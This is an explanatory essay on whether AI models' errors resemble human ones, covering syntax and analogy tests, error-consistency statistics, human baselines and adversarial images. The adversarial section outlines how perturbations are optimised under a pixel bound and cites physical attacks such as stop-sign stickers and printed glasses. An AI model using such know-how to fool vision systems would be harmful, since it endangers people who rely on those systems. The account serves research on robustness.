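In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "are" belongs to "keys" and "holds" belongs to "man". Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested whether language models track both links. They gave eight models, including four sizes of GPT-2, the beginning of such a sentence and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms. Without a phrase like "near the cabinet", the English models nearly always favoured the right form of the inner verb. With such a phrase added, they did worse than chance when the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural. People do better than chance on these sentences, and Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' grasp of syntax is brittle compared with ours.

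The human results came from an earlier experiment with 61 Italian students, which Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) describe in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. The students knew they were looking for mistakes. They each judged 540 sentences over two sessions, started each session with 40 practice sentences, and learned after every sentence whether they had answered correctly. The models received no instructions, practice or feedback.

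Andrew Lampinen therefore gave a language model examples too, putting two sentences in front of each test sentence. This was less information than the students had received. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) summarises the results. With two examples, a version of the model Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. A version with 70 billion parameters beat people on almost every type of sentence. Both versions improved significantly with eight examples.

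Chinchilla is several times larger than any version of GPT-2, so its size may explain part of the difference from the earlier results. But going from two examples to eight changed only the prompt. Eight sentences can hardly teach a network English grammar, so they more likely show it what kind of text should follow.

The fairer test removed one difference between models and people, but the models now did better. Lappin attributes this to memory. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has access to every earlier word in the sentence, while people lose track as clauses are added. Lappin counts this as a real difference in how the two process language. Under Firestone's first rule, researchers would also restrict the model's memory to something like a human's and check whether it then makes human errors.

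### Shuffled alphabets

Most people would say that if abc changes to abd, pqrs should change to pqrt. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat average human accuracy on several kinds of analogy, including this one. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then repeated the test with made-up alphabets, some with letters in a new order and some with symbols in place of letters. For example, if the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z and xyl changes to xyk, then kwbf should change to kwbz, because z comes after f. People solved such puzzles about as well as the originals, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

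Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly unless they can use a tool, such as one that runs code. On this view, the models failed at counting, not at analogy. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of positions, but can glance back at the alphabet on the page, which makes the task easier for them.

The reply is plausible for letter puzzles, but it may not explain all the evidence. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell reports that she and Lewis also altered number puzzles and analogies between short stories, and that in most cases people again coped with the changes better than the models. Trouble with counting letters can't explain a failure on a story analogy, though some other flaw in the test might.

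### Too little computation, and interference

A language model that has to answer at once is much like a person given one second to multiply 17 by 24. A standard model passes its input through its layers once to produce each token, and theorists have shown that a single pass cannot solve many multi-step problems. A model that writes out intermediate steps gets another pass for every token it writes, so it may solve a problem that it would fail when answering at once.

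Millière and Rathkopf describe a test of Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can run its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it answers, without writing anything. The model had to fill in the missing word or phrase in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few rounds it favoured "jars", which makes no sense, and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". Someone who saw only the first answer might conclude that the model didn't understand how containers work. Since the weights and the question stayed the same, the early answer shows only that the model needed more computation. This is one example, but the model's scores on reasoning tests also rose with the number of rounds.

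Interference is harder to notice from outside. A child who speaks two languages may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way. Something similar happened when researchers trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks first memorised the sums they had seen, and later developed a general method of adding. The memorised answers disrupted this method on new sums until further training removed them. During that period, a test would have suggested that the networks could not add, although the researchers could find a working method inside them.

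### Differences that remain

A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that may only be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to English. In the 1970s, researchers removed that obstacle by teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar that lets signers build new sentences. Firestone concludes that chimpanzees probably lack the competence for language.

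Firestone's example of such a difference in machines is judging whether two shapes are the same. In 2018 Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks on simple drawings. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance on same-or-different problems. In one case people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million.

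None of Firestone's three rules excuses the networks' failure. People did better than the networks, so giving the networks human limits would not help them, and Kim's group had ruled out sharpness of vision as an explanation. People and networks chose between the same two labels. The drawings did not obviously favour humans, since ducklings, pigeons and insects manage similar tasks. The failure was therefore good evidence that these networks lacked something people have, which Kim's group suspected was a way of representing separate objects.

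Later networks have done better. Funke's group got a network to solve such problems, though Firestone describes the method as inefficient brute force. In 2023 Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues reported that some transformers, trained first on large image collections and then on same-or-different pairs, were almost perfectly accurate even on kinds of images missing from those pairs. So Kim's result applies to nine networks and how they had learned, and it does not show that machines in general can't represent sameness.

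Correct answers need the same scrutiny as errors. Mitchell's group gave puzzles to people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3. In each puzzle, a pattern of coloured squares changes according to a hidden rule, and the group asked for both the resulting pattern and the rule. When people got the pattern right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models' other rules often relied on superficial details, and one used the sizes of the numbers that represented the colours.

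The test behind this apparent difference in representation wasn't quite even. People saw the puzzles in colour, while the models received them as grids of digits because they did badly with pictures. People who see only colours can't be misled by the fact that 8 is greater than 3. Firestone's second rule suggests giving people the digits too. If they then proposed rules about numbers, much of the difference would disappear.

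### When an excuse counts

One objection to this reasoning is that it can excuse any error, because a model's defenders can always blame some constraint and claim that the model has a hidden competence. The theory that machines are human-like would then be as hard to refute as the theory that they are alien, unless its supporters say which errors would count against it.

The linguist Roni Katzir goes further and holds that such excuses don't apply to language models. A person who stumbles over a sentence may recover with more time, but a model's output follows from its weights and the preceding text, so more time doesn't help it. When it fails, Katzir argues, its competence is at fault. Hu and Levy, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), reply that the probabilities a model assigns to text can be treated as its competence and its answers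 to questions as its performance. The two often differ. The glow-stick example also counts against Katzir, because Huginn did recover with more time. But Katzir is right that someone has to show that the extra time, or whatever else the excuse appeals to, makes a difference.

Infant researchers have faced this problem for longer, and Mitchell urged AI researchers to learn from them in her 2025 lecture *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"* at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. One of her examples began in 2007, when psychologists showed infants a puppet struggling up a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, and the psychologists inferred that infants prefer kind behaviour. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scenes with the helper. When they made it bounce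 only in the other scenes, the infants preferred the character that pushed it down. When it bounced in both, they showed no preference.

In 2015, the original study's first author replied that the new puppet shows had made it harder for infants to see what the climber was trying to do. This excuse came after the failure, but it was respectable because others could check its claim about the puppet shows and it came with new experiments. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper. This did not directly test the 2015 excuse, but it removed much of the reason for making it.

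An excuse is testable if it identifies a specific constraint and predicts what will happen when that constraint changes. If models fail the shuffled-alphabet puzzles because of the counting involved, a model that can run code to count positions should solve them. The same model without code should also fail at tasks that require counting but no analogies. People who work from memory, without the alphabet in front of them, should make the same mistakes as the models. An excuse proposed after the original result can be tested in the same way, and it fails if its predictions fail.

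Removing a constraint must not give away the answer. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but it was reading the questioner's face. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that it failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Examples in a prompt could help a model in the same way, for instance if the right verb in all of them happened to be singular. A careful experimenter would therefore also try uninformative examples of the same length and check that they don't help.

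Millière and Rathkopf consider looking inside the model the most direct test. They count a cause of failure as auxiliary if it lies in parts of the system that do not produce the correct answer when it succeeds. The memorised sums in the clock-arithmetic networks were auxiliary, because the method of adding was separate from them and worked once they were gone. If researchers search a network and find no such method, and no change to the test produces the right answer, there is little reason left to blame an auxiliary cause. The failure is then much less likely in a system with the human ability than in one without it, so it is the kind of evidence that people took the original error to be.

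## How much people differ from one another

People may read the same sloppily written digit differently, some as a 3 and others as a 5. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated about 20,000 digits that were meant to be ambiguous and collected about 117,000 answers from 246 people, who disagreed about more than half of the images. When a network reads a 5 where one person reads a 3, its answer may simply match another person's.

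Even if the input was familiar and the test was fair, a difference between a machine and a person means little until researchers have a human baseline, which is the measured range of differences between people. If two people disagree about an image as often as a person and a machine do, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the disagreement is no evidence either way.

### Counting shared errors

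Accuracy is a poor measure of likeness, because two observers can each label 80% of the images correctly and fail on completely different ones. In 2020 Robert Geirhos, who had worked on the picture of the cat with elephant skin, and two colleagues proposed a measure called error consistency. It shows whether two observers fail on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would produce. The formula is that of an older statistic, Cohen's kappa:

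κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items, and a κ of 0 means they share no more errors than expected by chance.

Suppose a person labels 80 of 100 images correctly and a model labels 90 correctly. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 72 images (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) and both to be wrong on 2 (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), so expected agreement is 0.74. Now suppose both are wrong on the same 8 images. The model alone is wrong on 2 images and the person alone on 12, which leaves 78 that both got right. Observed agreement is 0.78 + 0.08 = 0.86, and κ is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46.

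That is less low than it may sound, because the highest possible κ in this case is only about 0.62. The model made 10 errors, so it can share at most 10 of the person's 20. If it shared all 10, observed agreement would be 0.90 and κ would be 0.16 / 0.26.

κ has no such limit when two people are equally accurate. If each labels 80 of 100 images correctly and they share 12 of their 20 errors, their κ is 0.50. That is higher than the κ for the person and the model, although the model shared 80% of its errors and these two people shared only 60% of theirs. In the extreme case, a model that makes no errors gets a κ of 0 with everybody, the same as a model whose errors are unrelated to ours.

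In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain κ more intuitively, using an observer who copies some of another observer's answers and responds independently to the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share of answers copied. The same holds when a model of any accuracy is compared with a person who gets exactly half of the images right, so Klein and colleagues recommend using images hard enough that people get only half of them right.

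### A gap, but no reliable ranking

In 2021 Geirhos's group compared 52 networks with people on photographs distorted in 17 ways, for example by adding noise or reducing contrast. Usually four to six people saw each kind of distortion, and everyone sorted the images into 16 categories. People's errors were more consistent with one another's than with the networks' errors, by roughly 0.2 on the κ scale. Brain-Score later adopted these data.

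The original results had no margins of error. Klein and colleagues added them by drawing answers at random from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating κ. They did this thousands of times to see how much κ varied. In a simulation with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for a single κ was about 0.2 wide, as large as the gap between people and networks. Averaging over many conditions makes the final scores steadier, and the gap remained in the reanalysis.

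The ranking of the networks was less reliable. No network's interval was separate from those of its neighbours. On Brain-Score, any of the top ten could have been the second most human-like.

Klein and colleagues also point out that two people tend to be closer in accuracy than a person and a network. Pairs of people would therefore score higher even if networks found the same images difficult. The gap is probably real, but some of it may reflect how often networks fail rather than which images they fail on.

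Another drawback of testing with blur and noise is that models trained on web images have already seen plenty of both. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six more unusual distortions in *LAION-C*. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small stickers. Across all six, the best model labelled 67.5% of the images correctly, compared with 55.2% for the best of 19 students and 47.0% for the average student. The κ between models and students ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 (the main text gives 0 to 0.4).

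Li and colleagues conclude that the models succeed through strategies unlike ours, such as using the bits of background that remain visible. This is plausible, since at the strongest setting the stickers hide about 92% of the object. But the κ values can't support the conclusion, because each image went to only one student, so nobody can calculate how well two students would have agreed on these images. A model at 0.45 is far from human if two students would have scored 0.8, but as close to a student as another student is if they would have scored 0.4.

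### Two verdicts from 2026

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, took more care with the baseline. They reanalysed the 2021 data, but first sorted the distortions by how hard they were for people. For each distortion at each strength, they measured how far people's accuracy fell from its level on undistorted images, relative to how much people varied on those images. This put distortions that look nothing alike on one scale, which they divided into four levels of difficulty.

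At the hardest level, people were guessing and didn't agree with one another. A model couldn't be expected to agree with them either, so Xu and colleagues left those images out of the comparison. For the middle two levels, the researchers divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. They calculated agreement as the average of κ and a measure of how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer.

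None of the 31 models came close to human agreement overall. But several came near it on the second measure when the distortions were mild, so some images apparently mislead people and networks in the same direction.

Difficulty also changed which models looked most human. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, agreed with people better than vision transformers, which relate all parts of the image to one another, when distortions were mild. Vision transformers agreed better when distortions were strong. Xu and colleagues suggest that the convolutional networks' reliance on texture does little harm until a strong distortion destroys the texture. Someone who tested only mild distortions would have wrongly concluded that convolutional networks are also the more human-like design for difficult images.

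A few months later, Athreya and Malladi (2026) reached a different conclusion in *More Accurate, Less Human*. They studied how people and models group parts into wholes, and one of their tests used 80 black silhouettes of things like bears and bicycles. Ten people had labelled these for an earlier study, with an average accuracy of 72%. Three quarters of the 45 models were more accurate than that.

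The average κ between two of these people was 0.489. GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493), GPT-5.5 (0.510), GPT-5.4 (0.536) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589) reached that level. Athreya and Malladi call this parity with people rather than superiority, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes 0.489. Its score is also likely to be partly luck, because it is the best of 45 noisy scores. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored only 0.329 and 0.389, so there was no steady trend towards human-likeness.

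The two studies disagree mainly because they tested different models. Xu and colleagues tested image classifiers and models such as CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, but no large chat models. Athreya and Malladi also tested 15 models of these older kinds, and all scored below 0.489, with CLIP the highest at 0.453.

The tests also differed. Silhouettes remove texture and inner detail but keep the outline sharp, whereas Xu and colleagues used 14 kinds of distortion and also checked whether models gave the same wrong answers as people. A model could match people on silhouettes but not on blurred photographs. Testing the newer chat models on Xu and colleagues' images would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the tests.

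### Average or range

An average hides how much the ten people differed. The κ for two of them ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, depending on the pair. Athreya and Malladi also compared each person with the other nine together, which is nearly the same comparison that they made for the models. The least typical person scored 0.313 and the most typical 0.616. Counting the models that reach each of these values gives very different pictures of the same data:

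| Human baseline | κ | Models that reach it, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Most typical person, against the other nine | 0.616 | 0 |
| Average pair of people | 0.489 | 4 |
| Least typical person, against the other nine | 0.313 | 34 |
| Pair of people who agreed least | 0.150 | 45 |

Of the 45 models, 41 fall short of average human agreement, but so do some of the ten people. If "alien" means differing from people by more than they differ from one another, the least typical person is a better standard than the average. By that standard, 34 of the models are within the human range on this task, including all but one of the 23 closed models, such as GPT and Claude.

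This standard may be too easy to meet. ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, passes with a score of 0.315, and a slightly different set of silhouettes could have reversed that result. The range also depends on how many people take part. The least typical of 10,000 people would almost certainly score lower than the least typical of ten, so a model could enter the human range because researchers had recruited more volunteers. A percentile would be a better measure, for example that 95% of people agree with the group more than the model does, but ten people are too few to calculate one.

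### Which people count

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that it is surprisingly common for tests of human-likeness to include no people. It also presents human answers to several established tests. People often disagreed with the single answer counted as correct, so a machine's answer that is marked wrong may be the one most people would have given.

Tests that do include people often draw on a narrow group. The participants in LAION-C were university students with normal or corrected vision and no colour blindness, and Li and colleagues excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. These exclusions make sense if the aim is to find out how well people can do, but they can leave some human mistakes out of the baseline. A colour-blind student, for example, might have made different mistakes on the mosaics, which keep the rough colours of a photograph but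 destroy its edges.

The students also faced a performance constraint, since they saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to answer. In 2024 Netta Ollikka and colleagues reported that people beat networks at recognising objects in unusual poses if they have enough time. The same network could therefore look normal when compared with hurried adults and deficient when compared with adults who had more time.

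Children would change the baseline even more. Firestone's example of a small child with a low Brain-Score shows that a low score does not imply an inhuman mind. *DevBench* (2024) compares models with people of different ages, down to infants of 4 to 14 months. More accurate models tended to resemble people more closely at every age. This may be partly because even children answer many questions correctly, so an inaccurate model can't often agree with them.

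Whether a model's errors seem human can depend on whether it is compared with adults or children. Keller and Eisenmann describe two tests of how well GPT-4 tracks what other people believe. On one, GPT-4 solved about as many problems as six-year-olds. On the other, it scored about 10 percentage points below the human participants. The tests used different problems, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, someone who knew only the second result might have called GPT-4's errors inhuman when a child might have made them too. Keller and Eisenmann add that this ability also takes different forms across cultures and in people whose brains work differently.

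People can reach the same answer in different ways. Asked how many windows their home has, many people picture each room and count. People with aphantasia, who can't form mental images at will, often still get the right number, for instance by remembering facts about each room. So answering questions about rooms without anything like a mental picture does not by itself put a model outside the human range.

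Visual agnosia, in which people can see but fail to recognise objects, can produce errors as strange as a chatbot's. In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks describes handing a patient a glove. The patient called it a continuous surface folded in on itself, with five pouches, and suggested it might hold coins of five sizes. If a vision model had given this description, people would probably often cite it as an example of alien thinking.

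Whether the baseline should include Sacks's patient depends on the claim. If someone says that no human mind could represent a glove in this way, the patient is a counterexample, however rare his condition is. But if a hospital wants to know whether a model will misread scans in ways its doctors expect, the right baseline is those doctors, and the patient is irrelevant. If the baseline always included everyone, hardly any error could count as alien, because for almost any failure, someone with an injury or illness fails in the same way.

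### One person or a crowd

The largest comparison so far uses averages rather than typical or unusual individuals. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning, such as deciding how much blame someone deserves. For each question, they averaged the human answers and ten answers from each model. They then calculated R², the square of the correlation between the two sets of averages, which is 1 if they match perfectly. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 with images and 0.43 with video.

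To measure how well people match one another, Wu and colleagues randomly split the participants in half and compared the halves in the same way. The results, adjusted for the smaller groups, were 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92. Noise in the old data doesn't fully explain the models' shortfall. When 521 new people repeated 15 of the experiments, their average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, against 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Superior ability doesn't seem to explain the shortfall either, because Gemini was no more accurate than people on the 11 experiments with reported accuracy.

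The models may seem to lie far outside the human range because the benchmark is the match between group averages. A group's average is much more predictable than any one member's answers, because individual quirks cancel out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that any two people's answers have a correlation of 0.4, or an R² of 0.16. The averages of two groups of 40 such people would then match with an R² of about 0.93, the same as in the text experiments, but one person would match the average of 40 others with an R² of only about 0.39. A model with an R² of 0.59 would match the average better than that person does.

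These experiments show that no model is a good substitute for the average of a crowd. To find out whether the models differ from people more than people differ from one another, researchers would have to compare each participant with the rest, as Athreya and Malladi did for the silhouettes.

Using individuals as a baseline makes sense only if their differences are more than momentary slips. The results with ambiguous digits suggest that people do have their own lasting ways of reading digits. Wei and colleagues trained one network on the whole group's answers and then adjusted a copy for each of the 246 participants. The adjusted copies predicted their participants' answers about 5 percentage points better than the group network did, and the adjustment helped for 241 of the 246.

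Two people being compared may each press the wrong key or lose concentration, which lowers their κ. A model that always gives the same answer to the same image adds no such slips, so its κ with people could match the average of 0.489 between people even if the images difficult for it were somewhat different from those difficult for people. Testing the same people twice on the same silhouettes would show how large this advantage is.

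Models vary surprisingly little. Wu and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers were nearly identical, so to compare the spread of opinions they had to ask the models to state how often people would choose each option. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) compared the variability of models and people using recordings of 106 people who had each named as many words beginning with F as they could in one minute. They gave models each person's age, education and number of correct words, and asked them to play that person.

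Together the people named 476 different words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most varied model, gave about as many answers in total but only 226 different words, and one version of Grok gave only 62. Among the people, 201 words appeared on just one person's list, compared with 73 among Claude 3.7 Sonnet's simulated people.

Compared with a population of people, these models clearly fall outside the human range. But each model has one set of weights, and a single person who had to impersonate 106 strangers would probably also keep returning to "fun" and "fire". A fairer baseline for one model would be one volunteer who plays the game 106 times. Qiu and colleagues instead mixed the models, drawing each simulated person from a randomly chosen one, but the result was still less varied than the human group. They suspect the models' vocabularies overlap too much.

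*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a stricter standard for models of the brain, under which the variation among networks of the same design should match the variation among animals of a real species. Networks of the same design differ slightly when their training starts from different random weights, so researchers can treat them as individuals of one species. A design could fail this standard even if each of its networks, taken alone, could pass for an animal.

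A model could also fall within the human range on each test but have a combination of results that no person has. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most human-like errors on the silhouettes. But in another of Athreya and Malladi's tests, which involved picking the odd one out of three objects, it made the most common human choice only 40% of the time. Always picking the object in the same position would have scored 39%. Different people took the two tests, so we don't know whether anyone shares this combination of results. If researchers gave both tests to the same large group and found no one who did, Claude Opus 4.6 would be outside the human range in a way that neither test could reveal alone.

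## Adversarial images and the features behind them

The best-known adversarial image began as a photograph of a panda, which a network labelled correctly. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues then changed the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, and the network classified the altered image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

To make such an image, an attacker turns the usual training procedure around, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the picture until a wrong label becomes probable. For each pixel, a program calculates whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the probability of "gibbon". It changes all the pixels accordingly and repeats this several times, but never moves a pixel further than a small limit, ε, from its original value. If x is the original picture, the program looks for the change δ that makes

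P(gibbon | x + δ) as large as possible, with every pixel of δ between −ε and +ε

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and ε can be as low as 2. Changing one pixel by that amount hardly affects the model's output, but a photograph has many thousands of pixels, and the attacker chooses the changes so that their effects add up.

Some attackers instead produce meaningless coloured patterns that a network confidently classifies as a baseball or a bagel. Others use physical objects. Stickers on a stop sign have made a network classify it as a yield sign, and a pair of printed glasses made a face recognition system identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

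These errors looked like strong evidence of non-human perception because they did not seem to come from unclear or ambiguous images. The panda photograph looked ordinary, and people would agree on what it showed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) describes the common view that a machine must process such images in an alien way if it readily sees familiar objects in them. Contrary to researchers' expectations, many adversarial images also fooled networks with a different design or different training photographs from the one they were made for, often into giving the same wrong label. Random errors would not carry over like that, so the networks seemed to share something that people lack.

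### Patterns that predict but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks share useful clues. They define a feature as any rule f that turns a picture x into a number. Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

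useful: average of y · f(x) is above 0

robust: average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) that an attacker can reach is above 0

A non-robust feature helps a network classify images, but a small change to the image can make it indicate the wrong class. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a score for pointed ears is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while a score for very fine graining is +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. An attacker who can shift either score by 0.2 can lower a cat's ear score only to +0.8, which still indicates a cat, but can lower its graining score to −0.1, which indicates a dog. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features, just as it does with outline and texture.

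In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures. They began with a network that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it had been trained on adversarial images to resist them. For each training photograph, they chose another at random and altered it until the robust network's last internal layer responded to both in the same way. The altered picture contained the features the robust network relied on and little else that predicted the label. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way labelled normal photographs well and also resisted attacks. When they made the pictures using a standard network instead, the new network was again accurate but had almost no resistance. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training pictures, and changing them can largely remove it without changing the network's design.

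The other experiment is more surprising. Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They gave each photograph a new label at random and altered it slightly so that a standard network would classify it under that label. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog so that the network called it a cat, and label it "cat". To a person, the altered pictures look mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

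A stricter version of the experiment gave all images in a category the same wrong label. All dogs might be labeled cats, for example, and all cats frogs. A network that had learned from visible shapes would label dogs in the test set as cats and get almost everything wrong, but the network trained this way got 43.7% right. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with the earlier method and 64.4% with the stricter one, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

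Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the tiny changes contain information about real cats and dogs. This would also explain why the same adversarial image can fool several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs would pick up similar clues. When the researchers trained five network designs on the strictly mislabelled pictures, the designs that learned most were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often.

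### Were the clues really invisible?

A tiny change could also contain a faint trace of an ordinary visible feature. If the attacker makes the ears slightly more pointed in every picture labelled "cat", a network might learn about ears. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a very simple classifier that could use only robust features. Trained on the randomly mislabelled pictures, it got 23.5% of ordinary photographs right, so visible features explain at least part of the 63.3%. Trained on the strictly mislabelled pictures, it got 6.8%, worse than guessing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that they had designed the strictly mislabelled set to deal with this possibility.

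*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) uses unaltered pictures. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it got about 63% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs right, had it label all 50,000 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these photographs and their wrong labels got 49.7% of the test photographs right. In another experiment, a network that could read handwritten digits labeled pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labeled "8". A second network trained only on the clothing and these labels read 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace argues that the labels reveal how the first network makes decisions, and that the second network partly copies the first.

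Engstrom and colleagues accept this but say it amounts to their own hypothesis. The second network can have a different design, so it can't be copying weights. It can only copy features, and this helps it classify new photographs only if the features are useful. In Wallace's experiment, the first network may have learned that a green background suggests a frog, and so labelled a horse in a meadow "frog". The second network would then learn from the mislabelled photograph that green goes with frogs, which is often true.

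This is a good defence of the claim that the features are useful, but it doesn't show that they are strange, since anyone can see a green background. A network's ability to learn from mislabelled pictures is therefore not evidence of invisible features. Ilyas and colleagues' stricter version is better evidence, because the visible features pointed to the wrong label and the useful information came from changes that people hardly notice.

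Some adversarial images have nothing to do with useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made images that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such bugs exist. They claim only that bugs do not explain all adversarial images, and that fixing them would therefore not make networks safe from attack.

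### Alien perception or lens flare?

Ilyas and colleagues' features work on photographs the network has never seen, so they are not just noise in the training data. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, takes seriously the possibility that they are real patterns in the world that only machines perceive, but adds that they could also be processing artefacts.

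The riddle in Buckner's title comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green before some future time and blue after it. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that emeralds will be blue after that time. Goodman looked for a logical reason to prefer "green" and found none. He concluded that we prefer it because we have always used it.

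Another philosopher, W. V. Quine, thought evolution gives us some reason to trust the similarities that strike us as natural, because our ancestors survived partly by noticing similarities that were good guides to the future. But this doesn't show that features which strike us as unnatural must be bad guides. A network, which didn't evolve as we did, may have found features that are good guides but that evolution never equipped us to notice.

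Buckner's example from nature is colour vision. Most people have three types of colour-detecting cell in the eye, while many animals have more. Plumage that looks dull to us may have bold contrasts for a bird with four, and those contrasts may determine whether it finds a mate. A biologist who dismissed these contrasts because people can't see them would misunderstand the bird. By the same reasoning, we can't dismiss a network's features just because we can't see them.

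But a feature can also predict well without being part of the scene. We can use lens flare in a photo to work out where the sun is, although nobody standing there would have seen rings of light in the air. A mathematical example is the Gibbs overshoot, which appears when engineers approximate a signal that has a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from 0 to 1, the sum rises to about 1.09 next to the jump before it settles. Adding more waves makes this spike narrower but hardly lower. The spike is an excellent guide to where the jump is, even though the signal itself never exceeds 1.

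Buckner had a similar experience while cycling through a German forest, where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged shimmering patch in the field of vision. Buckner had no other such auras in Germany, so the aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

Buckner suggests telling the two apart by triangulation, which sociologists use when none of their methods is fully trustworthy. They ask the same question in several very different ways and place more trust in an answer that keeps coming up. Researchers would likewise train many kinds of network on the same data. A feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. But nobody yet knows which design choices produce which features, so it is hard to know what to vary. The same adversarial images fool several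 networks, which is only weak triangulation because those networks may share the design choice responsible. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares the features behind adversarial images across training paradigms and concludes that they are not real features.

Another way to test whether a feature is an artefact is to change it and see what else changes. Medicine that stops a migraine aura doesn't change the forest the person is looking at. But if changing a supposed feature of a protein changes how the protein folds, the feature is probably more than an artefact.

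A network that relies on an artefact to produce its labels still uses an internal state that people may not have, so Buckner's distinction has limited bearing on whether the network's representations are alien. The distinction settles whether the network has access to facts that we lack, as the bird does, or only has a quirk that we lack, as a person with migraines does compared with someone who has never had one.

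### Too many features in too little space

None of this explains how a change too small to see can have such a large effect inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the effect to the way networks store features. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 activations has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so if the network stores 100 features there, some directions must partly overlap. This is called superposition. It causes interference, in which an active feature makes the features that overlap with it seem slightly active too.

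reading of the target feature = its own activity + sum of (activity × overlap) over all other features

Suppose 100 features each overlap the target by 0.05, and an attacker nudges each of them by 0.2. Each adds only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the target, but together they add 100 × 0.01 = 1.0, as much as if the target had an activity of 1. If the nudges went up and down at random, they would mostly cancel out and typically leave about 0.1. In ordinary pictures only a few features are active at once, so the interference stays small and the network can learn to filter it out, but an attacker can create a combination that ordinary pictures never contain.

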